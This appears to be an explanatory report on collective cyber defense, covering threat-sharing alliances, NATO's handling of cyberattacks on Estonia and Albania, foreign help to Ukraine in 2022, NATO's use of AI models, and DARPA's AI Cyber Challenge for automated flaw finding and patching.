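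The Cyber Threat Alliance instead requires companies to contribute in order to get access. It had 33 member companies when Bouwman and colleagues described it in 2022, and they shared reports and indicators with one another before publication. Suppose, with invented figures, that sharing one finding costs a company $100 in lost advantage and is worth $10 to each of the other 32. Sharing it would create $320 of value for the others, but a company that gets their findings anyway will keep its own to itself. If each company must contribute one finding to receive the rest, each gives up $100 and gains $320.

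The rule works only if the alliance checks the quality of what members share, because they could otherwise meet their obligations with worthless data. The rule also excludes organizations that have nothing to share. A town water utility that sees two attacks a year cannot qualify, and it benefits only if it can afford to buy protection from a member.

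## What has NATO's collective cyber defense delivered?

NATO's members have promised to help one another in war, which goes beyond the information that a threat-sharing center gives its members. Under Article 5 of the 1949 North Atlantic Treaty, they treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Each ally decides for itself what help is necessary, and the help need not include force. The allies have invoked the clause once, after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2007 a cyberattack on Estonia, which had joined three years earlier, raised the question of whether Article 5 also covers attacks on computer networks.

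### Estonia in 2007

That spring the Estonian government moved the Bronze Soldier, a Soviet war memorial, from the center of Tallinn to a military cemetery. Many Estonians associated it with occupation, while many of the country's ethnic Russians saw it as a tribute to the dead. Riots broke out, and on April 27 attackers began to flood Estonian websites with traffic. These were distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which use many hijacked computers to overload a site until it can no longer serve real visitors.

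*2007 cyber attacks on Estonia*, by NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research center in Latvia, describes two waves of attacks. In the first, people shared simple attack tools on Russian-language forums and targeted the websites of the president, parliament, police, political parties and news media. The second, which began on May 4, used large networks of hijacked computers and also hit banks. The attacks peaked on May 9, when Russia celebrates its victory over Nazi Germany, and all stopped at once on May 19.

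Estonians did almost all their banking online, but the damage was modest. The two largest banks lost their web services for 45 to 90 minutes. CCDCOE's *Cyber attacks against Estonia (2007)* reports that the larger one, Hansabank, lost $1 million and that the biggest floods of traffic reached 90 megabits a second, less than many home internet connections can carry today. NATO StratCom COE repeats an estimate of total costs in the billions of euros, which is hard to believe because Estonia's economy produced about €16 billion that year.

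Estonia's national CERT organized the defense with help from other European CERTs, and NATO countries sent experts. Lauri Almann, then the defense ministry's top civil servant, said in AFCEA's *Cyber Attacks Reveal Lessons* that informal contacts were often vital. But when Estonia asked other countries to host backup copies of its websites, many refused for fear of being attacked themselves. The hosts would have borne the risk while Estonia got most of the benefit, and no agreement covered who should help or pay. Estonian organizations also protected themselves by blocking foreign traffic, which made their sites unreachable from abroad.

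Herzog (2011), in *Revisiting the Estonian Cyber Attacks*, credits Western countries with limiting the attacks' effects by working together. However, the defenders may not have ended the attacks. Estonia's president said his computer emergency response team had told him that daily attacks stopped exactly at midnight because the attackers had paid for hijacked computers only until then.

The allies had two main reasons for not invoking Article 5. The first was that nobody had died, and the Bertelsmann Foundation notes that Article 5 was then thought to require loss of life. The second was that nobody could prove who was responsible. Estonia's foreign minister said that some attacks came from Russian government computers, but attackers could have hijacked those too. Russia denied involvement and refused to help the investigation. Estonia convicted one person, a student who had attacked a political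 party's website.

### From a research center to cumulative attacks

NATO approved its first cyber defense policy in January 2008. Later that year, Estonia and six other members opened the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn. Estonia had proposed the centre before the attacks. It does research and training but does not defend any country's networks. Its best-known product is the Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber conflict. The first edition, in 2013, focused on attacks that amount to acts of war (Route Fifty's *Cyber attacks 10 years on* (2017)). The 2017 edition added the far more common operations that fall short of war. The manual gives governments shared terms for arguing about an attack, but it is not legally binding.

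The center also runs Locked Shields, a yearly exercise in which national teams defend simulated networks against live attacks. Nearly 4,000 people took part in April 2026, according to *NATO teams up with Norway and Iceland* (2026) from NCIA, the agency that runs NATO's computer networks. Exercises like this create the informal contacts that Almann found so useful, but it is hard to measure how much they improve defense in a real attack.

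At their 2014 summit in Wales, the allies declared that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5. The North Atlantic Council, where every member has a veto, would decide case by case whether one had. Defense News (2018) reported that a response could include sanctions, cyber operations or conventional forces. The declaration settled whether a cyberattack could count at all, which had been an open question in 2007. It did not create a cyber force or oblige any ally to respond in a particular way.

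The Cyber Defence Pledge followed at the 2016 Warsaw summit. Each ally promised to strengthen its own networks and report its progress every year. Strengthening each network was a reasonable aim for a weakest-link problem, but the pledge has no penalty for falling short. The allies also don't publish results by country, so critics can't identify those that lag, as they do with defense spending.

In 2021 the allies added that a series of significant malicious cyber activities might together amount to an armed attack. This was meant to close a loophole, since an attacker could otherwise split one damaging campaign into many small ones. AI makes the loophole more important because, at the price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run in the British test, an attacker could break into hundreds of poorly defended organizations for less than the cost of one missile. But the allies have not said over what period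 they would add up attacks, or how certain they must be that one actor was behind them all.

### Albania considers Article 5

Albania came closer than Estonia to testing these commitments. On July 15, 2022, hackers attacked the government's computer systems. CCDCOE's *Homeland Justice operations against Albania (2022)* dates related activity to October 2021. A group calling itself HomeLand Justice claimed responsibility and objected to Albania sheltering about 3,000 members of an Iranian opposition group. Microsoft and the FBI helped investigate, and on September 7 Prime Minister Edi Rama blamed Iran and cut diplomatic relations (The Cipher Brief).

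AFP's *NATO condemns alleged Iranian cyberattack on Albania* (2022) reported that NATO condemned the attack the next day and promised to help Albania strengthen its defenses. The attackers struck again a day later. They may have been retaliating for the break in relations, but NATO's statement evidently did not stop them.

In October Rama said that Albania had considered invoking Article 5 because the attacks were so debilitating, according to Cyware's *Albania weighed invoking NATO's Article 5 over Iranian cyberattack* (2022), which summarizes a Politico report. This is hard to reconcile with his September 7 statement, reproduced by USIP, that the damage was minimal compared with the attackers' goals, though the second attack may explain part of the change. A request would have needed every ally's agreement, and a refusal would have shown other attackers how much they could do without provoking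 a joint response.

Albania got its most concrete help from individual countries and companies. The FBI and Microsoft helped, and the US military's Cyber Command sent a defensive team (Crisis Group). In October, Rama also agreed to work with the head of the cyber agency of Israel, which is not a NATO member (The Algemeiner, *Albania's Prime Minister in Israel to Foster Cybersecurity Cooperation*, 2022). Codreanu's study of NATO's cyber policy calls the alliance's own response vague, both in its public statements and in the immediate aid it announced. According to Martin, Rama later said that Albania was getting less support than it wanted.

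### The Integrated Cyber Defence Centre

At their July 2024 summit in Washington, the allies agreed to create the NATO Integrated Cyber Defence Centre at the alliance's military headquarters in Mons, Belgium. NATO already had a team there that guarded its own networks around the clock and an operations center that briefed commanders and coordinated cyber activity. The new center, modeled on Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was to bring civilian and military staff together with experts from member countries and industry.

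Some officials had wanted the center to do more, and early suggestions included a command to run joint cyber operations, as NATO's maritime, air and land commands do in their fields. The negotiators appear to have dropped the idea (The Record). A NATO representative said the center is meant partly to share information, so that all allies know what the others are doing (Techzine's *NATO opens cyber hub in Mons, Belgium*). The center may therefore help an ally under attack find the right experts faster than Estonia did, but it can't order anyone to send them.

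It is not clear from NATO's public statements how much of the center was working by late 2026. After the 2025 summit in The Hague, the Council still listed it among the capabilities in which allies were increasing investment, but NATO's (2026) list of the main announcements from the July 2026 summit did not mention it. NATO does seem to be spending more on cyber defense in general. DiMolfetta and Konkel (2026), in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says*, reported on December 2 that an official said this spending had risen tenfold.

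### What the allies keep to themselves

Allies that can attack other countries' networks may offer to do so for a NATO operation, but they keep the tools and operators under national control. They do this because an attack tool often depends on a flaw that the target doesn't know about, and it stops working once somebody patches the flaw. Every additional person who knows how the tool works makes a leak more likely. Conventional forces are easier to share because a tank doesn't lose value when allies learn how it works. As a result, a small member like Estonia cannot count on using American or British cyber weapons, even in a crisis that affects the whole alliance.

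Each ally also remains responsible for defending its own national networks, and some are better defended than others. Estonia invested heavily after 2007, while Albania was looking for outside help in 2022. An attacker who wants to embarrass NATO can choose the member that is easiest to break into. NATO's own networks are also vulnerable. Codreanu notes that a hacktivist group obtained unclassified NATO documents and published them online in 2023.

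Attribution, or identifying an attacker, takes a long time. Albania needed 54 days from the first attack to its public accusation, even with help from the FBI and Microsoft. In 2024, Estonia accused Russian military intelligence officers of breaking into its ministries in 2020. Such delays make a forceful response harder, since governments would have to justify it as self-defense long after the attack had ended.

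### Does a vague threshold deter attackers?

NATO has deliberately avoided saying how serious a cyberattack must be to trigger Article 5. In 2017 its officials would say only that they did not rule out invoking it over a serious attack on critical military and civilian infrastructure (C4ISRNET (2017)). Supporters argue that a published threshold would tell attackers how much they could safely do and would commit the allies in advance to a fight they might not want.

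A simple model, with invented figures, shows when this works. Suppose attacks range in severity from 0 to 100. The attacker gains as many points as the attack is severe, unless the allies retaliate, in which case it gains nothing and loses 60. If the allies announce that they will retaliate at 50, the attacker stops at 49. If they keep the threshold secret and the attacker thinks every level equally likely, an attack of severity s brings retaliation with probability s/100. The attacker's expected gain is then

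s × (1 − s/100) − 60 × s/100,

which is largest at s = 20. Vagueness cuts the severity of the attack by more than half.

The benefit of a vague threshold depends on the attacker expecting the allies to identify it. If it has an even chance of escaping blame, the risk of retaliation halves and its best choice rises from an attack of severity 20 to one of 70. With an announced threshold, it would still choose 49. So vagueness can make attacks worse when attribution is unreliable. An attacker sure of being identified will also move up from 20 to 40 if it has seen attacks of severity 40 go unanswered.

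RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argued during the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia that hijacked computers gave Russia enough deniability to delay any legal challenge until the political damage was done. NATO StratCom COE thinks that staying below the Article 5 threshold was probably essential for Russia. *Estonia Two-and-A-Half Years Later*, a scholarly article, found that many nations benefited from keeping the rules vague, perhaps because they were conducting cyber operations of their own.

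Sorin Ducaru, a former NATO assistant secretary general, told Defense News that the 2014 declaration had deterred large-scale attacks like the one on Estonia. No ally has since suffered a cyberattack that most governments would call an act of war, but such attacks have been rare outside NATO too, so the declaration may not be the reason. Less severe attacks have continued. In its 2025 statement, reported in Odessa Journal's *NATO condemns Russian cyber attacks as threat to allied security*, the Council listed Russian operations against government bodies and critical infrastructure in several member countries and promised to respond "at a time and manner of our choosing". This pattern fits the critics' argument better than Ducaru's. Based on the model, faster attribution would probably help more than a clearer threshold.

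### What NATO does with AI

NATO's most visible use of frontier models is defending its own networks. NCIA gives the alliance's core institutions access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models through Daybreak, the company's program for vetted defenders. The institutions can use the models to review code, investigate suspicious activity and test fixes (Zorz (2026), in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*). National agencies in France, Germany and Poland also have access, but NCIA's arrangement doesn't cover every member's hospitals and ministries.

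The CCDCOE has also started training people to use AI in attacks. Participants in its November 2026 Crossed Swords exercise, which practices offensive cyber operations alongside conventional ones, built and tested AI agents in Daybreak (Kovacs (2026), in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*). The organizers emphasized keeping humans in charge.

OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published on November 17, put NATO's use at up to 300 billion tokens a month. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and this count includes both. An AI agent can use many tokens because it may reread much of its working material at every step. If an agent reads 100,000 tokens at each of 1,000 steps, one session uses 100 million tokens, and 3,000 such sessions a month, or about 100 a day, would use all 300 billion.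 That is a substantial but not extraordinary amount for an organization of NATO's size.

"Up to" also means that the figure is a peak, and OpenAI did not specify the period it covers, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) points out. The figure also doesn't show how many flaws NATO found or fixed, or whether it stopped any attacks. Zorz gives only the volume of use for NATO, but reports results for other users. The EU's cyber agency found four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and Poland's national CERT helped to find six in the software of a network equipment maker. All ten now have fixes. NATO's costs are still under study. NCIA's general manager, Dylan Browne, said that the agency would use what it learns about token consumption to control costs and compare rival products.

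## What did Ukraine's cyber defense in 2022 show?

Ukraine was not a NATO member, so no ally was obliged to help it under Article 5 when Russia launched its full-scale invasion on February 24, 2022. It still got far more help defending its networks than Albania, a member, did later that year. Governments sent specialists and money, and American technology companies donated services worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Russian hackers did much less damage than many experts had expected. Several participants credit the help from abroad, but Russia's mistakes, its use of missiles and Ukraine's own skill could also explain the result.

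### Eight years of practice

When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Ukraine was poorly prepared for attacks on its networks. Some of its cybersecurity policy documents dated from Soviet times, its agencies did not share information, and the government relied heavily on Russian software and hardware. The attacks that followed pushed Ukraine to improve its defenses. In May 2014, defenders found malicious software in the election commission's computers minutes before the software would have announced a false result in the presidential election. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 200,000 customers for a few hours, and they attacked the grid again a year later. In 2017, Russian hackers used a popular Ukrainian tax program to spread NotPetya, which destroyed data at Ukrainian banks, railways and government agencies and then at companies around the world.

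Brooks's *What America Learned from Cyber War in Ukraine* traces US help in these years, using public records and interviews with American officials, soldiers and company staff, most of them anonymous. Interviewees thought highly of slow, practical work, such as the California National Guard's training of Ukrainian soldiers and the US Energy Department's help in protecting the grid. They thought much less of the most publicized project, a $37 million program that USAID, the American foreign aid agency, began in 2020, and several did not know where the money had gone. But the program was meant to build up a Ukrainian cybersecurity industry over many years, and the pandemic interrupted it, so it had not had a fair test when the war began.

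In late 2021, when an invasion looked likely, the US military's Cyber Command sent several dozen specialists to Ukraine. They spent about 70 days looking for weaknesses in three of the country's major networks and left before the fighting began. They could recommend repairs but not make them, so the Ukrainians made the repairs.

In January 2022, Microsoft found data-destroying software on Ukrainian government computers. The company had an office in Ukraine but no contacts among senior technology officials, so it asked the White House for an introduction. When the war began a month later, Microsoft and the Ukrainian officials knew whom to call. Brooks considers relationships like this the most important lesson of the prewar aid.

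### Moving the government's data abroad

Ukrainian law had long banned public authorities from keeping data in the public cloud, on computers rented over the internet from companies such as Amazon. The government therefore kept all its servers in its own buildings, where Russian missiles could reach them. Parliament lifted the ban on February 17, 2022. According to Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022), officials then worked with the company to move many of the central government's most important data and services within ten weeks. The move covered 20 ministries and more than 100 state agencies and state-owned companies. Amazon also moved government data.

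An early Russian missile strike hit a government data center, and NATO CCDCOE's *Ukraine's Cyber Defence Evolution* (2026) describes Russian troops seizing data centers and network equipment in Kherson. But many Ukrainian services kept running from data centers elsewhere in Europe. In 2007, fear of attack had kept many countries from hosting Estonian websites. Helping Ukraine added less risk for technology companies because Russian hackers were already attacking them. Schroeder's *Building the digital front line* (2025) quotes one executive: "we were already targeted on a daily basis."

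The move is the clearest success of the joint effort, but it mainly protected data from missiles and soldiers. Microsoft's great advantage against hackers was that so many Ukrainian computers already ran its software. It could write code to recognize a new destructive program within hours and send that code to machines in Ukraine and elsewhere. The Ukrainian government also gave it special legal permission to remotely switch on a protective setting on devices in government and across the country. Normally each organization's staff would have to do this, and the slowest would stay exposed. This removed part of the weakest-link problem, although few governments would give a foreign company such power in peacetime.

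Other companies gave more specialized help. Google and Cloudflare offered Ukrainian users extra or free protection, and Cloudflare set local servers to disable themselves if they lost their connection. Cisco built a device that kept electrical substations synchronized when Russia jammed GPS signals. Britain's foreign ministry paid private security companies to work under the direction of Ukrainian agencies. Industry experts told Schroeder that this arrangement was very effective.

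### Volunteers

Early offers of help were hard to coordinate. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, said he sent more than 4,000 requests to companies, governments and other organizations in the first month of the war. Ukrainian offices often sent the same request to several companies, hoping one would respond, so some companies prepared help that nobody needed.

The Cyber Defense Assistance Collaborative, a nonprofit group, tried to fix this. Gregory Rattray and other cybersecurity executives founded it to match Ukrainian needs with what companies could offer. One of its representatives said in May 2024 that it had arranged $20 million to $30 million of assistance. Its work has since slowed, partly because it lacked money and partly because companies that had found their Ukrainian contacts no longer needed an intermediary. Much of what it saved its members was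 the work of finding partners, which they had to do only once.

The IT Army of Ukraine is a group of volunteers whom Fedorov's ministry recruited after the invasion, mainly to attack Russian targets. They have defaced or taken down the websites of Russian banks and government agencies and disrupted military supply chains. Brooks judged their overall strategic effect unclear. Counting the sites they took down would not settle the question, because a site flooded with traffic usually works again once the flood stops. NATO CCDCOE also credits the volunteers with useful defensive work, including sharing data about attacks, but notes that their legal status was ambiguous.

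### Why companies helped for free

Companies gave much of the early help without payment from Ukraine or a request from an allied government. Schroeder asked executives why, in interviews and in workshops that also included officials. Nearly all the company participants said the war had an obvious victim and aggressor.

Companies also had business reasons to defend Ukrainian networks. Many already had staff and customers in Ukraine. Defending the networks let them see Russian methods early, which one executive called a "gold mine", and they could use what they learned to protect paying customers elsewhere. They could also test products in a war and show the results to other buyers. Such private benefits make free-riding less tempting, as Sandler's model of alliances predicts.

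The companies' motives were probably more mixed than the interviews suggest, since executives have reason to stress the noble ones. Schroeder interviewed people from companies active in Ukraine, who cannot fully explain why other companies stayed away. Company representatives on both sides of the Atlantic told Schroeder that they could not keep supporting Ukraine without government help.

### Did pooling save Ukraine?

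In June 2022, Microsoft wrote that cyber defenses in the war had "proven stronger than offensive cyber capabilities". It had counted Russian attempts to use destructive software against 48 Ukrainian agencies and companies, and reported that defenses had succeeded far more often than they had failed. Microsoft sells the products it was praising, and it sees attacks on its cloud customers much better than attacks on other networks.

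*Evaluating the International Support to Ukrainian Cyber Defense* (Beecroft, 2022) was more cautious. It drew on ten interviews, nine with people from companies or a government that had taken part in the defense and one with a Ukrainian official. Ukrainian officials believed that foreign help had been vital and had helped stop an attempt to disrupt the electrical grid. It also let Ukraine respond to far more incidents than it could have alone. This is credible testimony about particular attacks, but the interviewees had little reason to play down their own work. Dozens of company representatives told Schroeder that their companies often couldn't tell how much they had achieved.

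Russian planning failures are a serious rival explanation. Russia's leaders expected to win within days, so they had little reason to prepare a long cyber campaign. Beecroft found that Russia began with a few carefully planned operations, such as an attack on the satellite company Viasat an hour before its troops crossed the border. It then fell back on flooding websites with traffic and sending deceptive emails. A more damaging attack on infrastructure would probably have needed many months of preparation. If poor planning was the reason, Ukraine should have suffered worse attacks once Russia had time to prepare them. In late 2023, hackers took down Kyivstar, one of Ukraine's largest telephone companies, after spending months inside its network. Ukraine had by then received almost two years of foreign aid, so the attack suggests that lack of preparation had held Russia back in 2022.

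Russia also had less need to hack targets it could destroy with missiles. The 2015 attack on the grid left customers without power for a few hours, while a missile can destroy equipment that takes months to replace. Russia still launched about 800 cyberattacks on Ukrainian targets by the end of March 2022, and it also tried to hack the grid. Missiles may explain why Russia put less effort into its cyberattacks, but not why so many of them failed.

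Brooks's interviewees agreed that Ukrainians had done the vast majority of the work on their own systems. Most also thought the country's cybersecurity was still underdeveloped, and one industry leader had rarely seen a Ukrainian organization run its security the way a comparable American one would. Through eight years of attacks, Ukraine had mainly gained skilled people with practice in recovering quickly. They also made foreign help more effective, because someone in Ukraine had to act on the warnings and repair the networks. A country without them would probably have gained less from the same aid.

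Defenders' successes are also easier to see than some of their failures. A wiped computer is obvious, but a spy can read a ministry's email for years without anyone noticing. None of the participants, including the largest companies, had a full picture of Russian operations, and Beecroft thought Russia might already have been collecting valuable intelligence. In March 2022, a Russian group broke into a government network in Vinnytsia, and two days later Russia fired eight cruise missiles at the city's airport. Microsoft did not show that the hackers helped choose the target, but the timing suggests why hidden intrusions matter. Microsoft also found that 29% of the Russian intrusion attempts it detected outside Ukraine had succeeded, and it thought this figure understated Russia's success.

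The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Microsoft's. Pooling saved data that Russia would otherwise have destroyed or captured, and it stopped some attacks. It probably also made a poorly prepared Russian campaign less effective, but nobody knows how well pooling would have worked against a well-prepared one.

### From donations to state aid

Microsoft said in June 2022 that it had given a total of $239 million, including $107 million of services for the cloud move. That November, Microsoft's *Extending our vital technology support for Ukraine* (2022) put the total above $400 million, including a new commitment. Microsoft (2026) puts it above $700 million and extends free cloud services to public bodies through the end of 2027. More than half of that total was given or promised within nine months of the invasion. These are Microsoft's own figures, which include humanitarian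 aid and may be well above what the services cost it to provide.

Governments built permanent channels for aid more slowly. In September 2023, Estonia and Luxembourg launched the IT Coalition, which supplies Ukraine's armed forces with communications, software and cyber defense. Eleven states set up the Tallinn Mechanism that December to coordinate civilian cyber aid, such as equipment, training and help with incidents. The mechanism had more than 25 projects under way or complete by March 2026, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine.

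The Tallinn Mechanism's members may have counted their 2025 funding twice. The Government of Sweden's *Tallinn Mechanism Partners Commit Over 241.7 million euros* (2025) reported a total of €241.7 million in the autumn of 2025, including €60.9 million for that year. The Italian Foreign Ministry's *Statement from 9th Tallinn Mechanism Meeting* (2026) gave a total of €302.6 million in March 2026, which is exactly €60.9 million more.

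| Aid | Reported value | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2022 to June 2026 | More than $700 million | Microsoft |
| IT Coalition, 2024 and 2025 | €1.1 billion, for the armed forces | Estonia's defense ministry |
| Tallinn Mechanism, December 2023 to March 2026 | €241.7 million to €302.6 million | Member governments |
| Cyber Defense Assistance Collaborative, to May 2024 | $20 million to $30 million | The collaborative |

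The figures cannot be added together because their categories overlap and include different things. But even on the higher estimate, the Tallinn Mechanism's members together have committed less than Microsoft says it has given.

American government support has shrunk. USAID had allocated more than $200 million to Ukraine's cybersecurity over five years, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine becomes easy target for Russian hackers*, which cites Bloomberg. President Trump froze foreign aid in January 2025, and Estonia's cyber ambassador, Tanel Sepp, said that roughly half of the cyber aid delivered through the Tallinn Mechanism then disappeared (The Record, *Europe urged to seize ‘opportunity’ by replacing US funding*, 2025). The State Department kept one USAID cyber program for Ukraine, according to The Cipher Brief's *USAID Cuts Demolish Cyber Assistance to U.S. Allies and Partners*, and the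 Tallinn Mechanism still listed the United States as a member that autumn.

The freeze also hurt the United States. One of the projects it disrupted was meant to supply backup systems and detection tools to Ukraine's grid operator, its tax service and the Chernobyl nuclear plant. dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology news site, reported that the contractor had also helped Ukraine and CISA share information about threats, which gave the Americans early knowledge of Russian methods.

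European and other partners have replaced only part of the money. In a November 9, 2026 statement, *Україна запропонувала новий механізм оперативної кібердопомоги на зустрічі Талліннського механізму в Римі*, the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine said that the Tallinn Mechanism, which Spain had joined as its fifteenth member, had allocated more than €32.4 million so far that year. That was a little over half the 2025 figure, with less than two months left. Ukraine asked for a special fund that could pay for urgent needs quickly, which suggests that the existing process is too slow for emergencies.

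The number of incidents that Ukraine's national CERT identified rose from 2,541 in 2023 to more than 5,600 by early December 2025, according to Estonia's development agency (ESTDEV, 2025). Defenses have not necessarily got worse, because better monitoring also finds more attacks. But the workload has more than doubled while the Tallinn Mechanism's new funding has probably fallen.

### What another country could count on

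The sympathy that led companies to help Ukraine in 2022 depended on an unusually clear case. Russia had sent tanks across the border, so no one had to trace the attack through hijacked computers before deciding whom to help. A country that suffered only cyberattacks, from an attacker that denied responsibility, could wait weeks for the same certainty, as Albania did.

Companies that helped Ukraine also risked little business by doing so. Schroeder cites a 2024 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which examined 18 American technology companies that gave Ukraine direct help on the battlefield or kept its essential services running. None had significant economic or financial ties to Russia. Many American technology companies sell or manufacture in China, so they might be more hesitant to help a government in conflict with China.

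Ukraine's arrangements also left it dependent on American companies. NATO CCDCOE surveyed and interviewed 39 people from 21 Ukrainian organizations between August and October 2025. More than 85% of the organizations relied heavily on American providers, and several technical experts said that switching would mean completely rebuilding their systems. The sample is small, and the researchers warn that it may not represent the whole country, but the finding is consistent with the government's rapid move to American cloud services. Companies can also withdraw their support, as Elon Musk threatened to do when he said he would stop paying for Ukraine's use of the Starlink satellite network.

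Most respondents accepted the dependence because Russian missiles and hackers threatened data in Ukraine more than foreign courts threatened data abroad. Their other main concern was coordination. In an emergency, personal contacts, often over Signal or WhatsApp, frequently worked better than official channels, but these connections can fail when one person changes jobs.

Other countries could arrange such help in advance. The EU is setting up a Cyber Reserve of private companies under contract to assist when a country's own resources run out, and Ukraine has begun the process of joining. Under a contract, help doesn't depend on sympathy, and both sides know who will pay. But contracts don't increase the number of experts, and much of the help to Ukraine depended on a few skilled people whose employers worried about burnout.

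This shortage would matter more against an attacker with strong AI. The months it took to prepare a damaging operation helped protect Ukraine in 2022. AISI's tests on simulated company networks suggest that AI can shorten that work, although no one has shown that it does so for attacks on a power grid. Donors were also able to concentrate on one country. If an attacker struck thirty countries in the same week, all of them could get software updates as quickly as Ukraine did, but on average each would get only a thirtieth of the experts' time.

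## Can free AI tools let small defenders find and fix flaws?

An expert can help only a few organizations at a time, but any number of people can copy a program that finds and repairs flaws once somebody has paid to write it. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, paid for such programs through the AI Cyber Challenge, a public contest that ran from 2023 to 2025. In Olson and Zeckhauser's terms, DARPA was the large member that values a public good enough to pay for it alone.

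### The contest and its rules

Contestants in DARPA's competition built cyber reasoning systems that had to find and patch vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. DARPA chose open-source code because hospitals, banks and power companies depend on it and volunteers maintain much of it. Forty-two teams competed for places in the final. Trail of Bits (2025), a New York security company that entered a team, reports that the seven finalists received $2 million each to improve their systems for another year. The top three teams in the final, held in the summer of 2025, won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

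According to DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), teams had to release their systems as open source to receive their prize money, and all seven did. The prizes worked like Olson's selective incentives, since each team earned a private reward for producing something everyone could use.

In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyzed the final using the organizers' records and the teams' code. The organizers planted flaws in copies of real open-source projects. They wrote most of these flaws for the final, so that no AI model could have seen the answers in training. The teams' systems ran for about 143 hours, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for commercial AI models. Some tasks covered a project's whole code and others only a recent change to it.

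A patch earned up to six points, proof that a flaw existed up to two, and a correct verdict on another tool's bug report up to one. Teams could earn up to seven more points by correctly linking their findings about the same flaw, and could lose up to seven for a wrong link. Late answers earned as little as half the points.

The organizers then multiplied the score for each task by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of the team's submissions that were correct. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, and one that was right half the time lost only 6%. Maintainers would probably be less forgiving, because they would have to read and reject every wrong patch.

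### From source code to a tested patch

A user gives the system a project's source code in the format of OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that continually tests more than 1,000 open-source projects. The format includes build instructions and small test programs that feed data into the project's code.

RoboDuck, the entry from the security company Theori, closely examines only the most promising reports of possible flaws. It collects these reports from a conventional code checker and from AI models. Most are false alarms, including around 99.9% of those from the conventional checker (Theori, 2025). An AI model first scores every report for about $0.001 each, and then a more thorough AI agent examines at most the top-scoring fifth, for about $0.50 each. For 10,000 reports, this costs at most about $1,010, compared with $5,000 if the agent examined them all.

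Next, the system needs an input that crashes the program. The usual method is fuzzing, which means running the program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs. Random changes seldom produce a file that a complex program will accept, so most teams also had AI models write scripts that generate valid but unusual inputs.

The system then confirms the flaw by running the input again, but this step can fail. One planted flaw caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that replayed the input once threw away a correct finding.

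Trail of Bits' system, Buttercup, groups crashes with the same cause and passes them to seven AI agents, which study the code and draft a patch. Buttercup then checks that the input no longer crashes the program and that the program's other functions still work (Trail of Bits, *Buttercup is now open-source!*, 2025). If either check fails, the agents revise the patch and try again.

A patch can pass these checks and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, the planted flaws and the inputs that caused the crashes. People then read the 53 patches that had passed every automatic check and found mistakes in 20. A common mistake was to limit how many times a loop could run without correcting the error that made it endless.

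*From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports a similar result from a later review of 630 AI-written patches, in which 20% to 40% passed the automatic checks but were wrong. Collecting patches from several systems and picking the one most likely to be correct reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

The model costs for Claude Code and a second simple patching agent came to $341, but reviewing their patches by hand took two person-weeks. A small project that used these tools would avoid most of the work of writing patches but would still have to do most of the work of reviewing them.

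### What decided the final

The three prize-winning systems relied on AI to different degrees.

| Team and system | Main approach | Score | Share of patches that were correct | Spending in the final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta, Atlantis | Several independent systems, combining conventional tools with AI | 392.8 | 84% | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits, Buttercup | Conventional tools, with AI at selected steps | 219.4 | 79% | $39,600 |
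| Theori, RoboDuck | AI reasoning about code, with conventional tools as a backup | 210.7 | 32% | $31,800 |

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two South Korean universities, built three flaw-finding systems that shared as little as possible, so that a failure in one would not stop the others. It would submit a patch only if it had a crashing input to test it against. Hours before the deadline, the team found and fixed a line of code that would have skipped patching any file with "fuzz" in its path, which could have included every file in the contest. It later learned that the project names in the final would not have triggered the error.

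Theori submitted patches for flaws it could not prove. Three of them correctly fixed real flaws, which shows that AI can sometimes repair a flaw from reading code alone. But the team lost 16.3 points for its many wrong or duplicate patches. Without that penalty, it would have finished second and won another $1.5 million. Most of the errors came in bursts on one or two tasks, so untested patches may not have been the main cause.

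Zhang and colleagues concluded that stability and accuracy decided the contest. Trail of Bits' system showed no activity after the third of seven phases, and Theori's showed none after the fourth. Team Atlanta's system kept working and built most of its lead in the later phases. Basic methods could handle about half of the 63 planted flaws. Ordinary fuzzing exposed 34, and Claude Code correctly patched 33. A system that applied such methods reliably would have placed in the top three.

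Members of three finalist teams, including the winner, and of a company that helped run the contest co-wrote the study, so they have a stake in its findings. However, the organizers' logs support their account of which systems stopped. The results for basic methods are better than they would be in real use, because the researchers showed the fuzzers where to look and gave the patching agents proof of each flaw.

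AI still helped the teams' systems find 22 planted flaws that ordinary fuzzing missed, 15 of them in tasks limited to a recent code change. Models seem to do best when given a rough location to search, so a small project with little money would probably do well to check each new code change before paying for a search of the whole codebase.

### What the headline numbers mean

The systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68% of those planted and 80% of those found). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* gave 77% and 61% for the final because the organizers then believed they had planted 70 flaws, a number they later corrected to 63. CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* repeated those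 percentages. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found, but it is a share of all 63.

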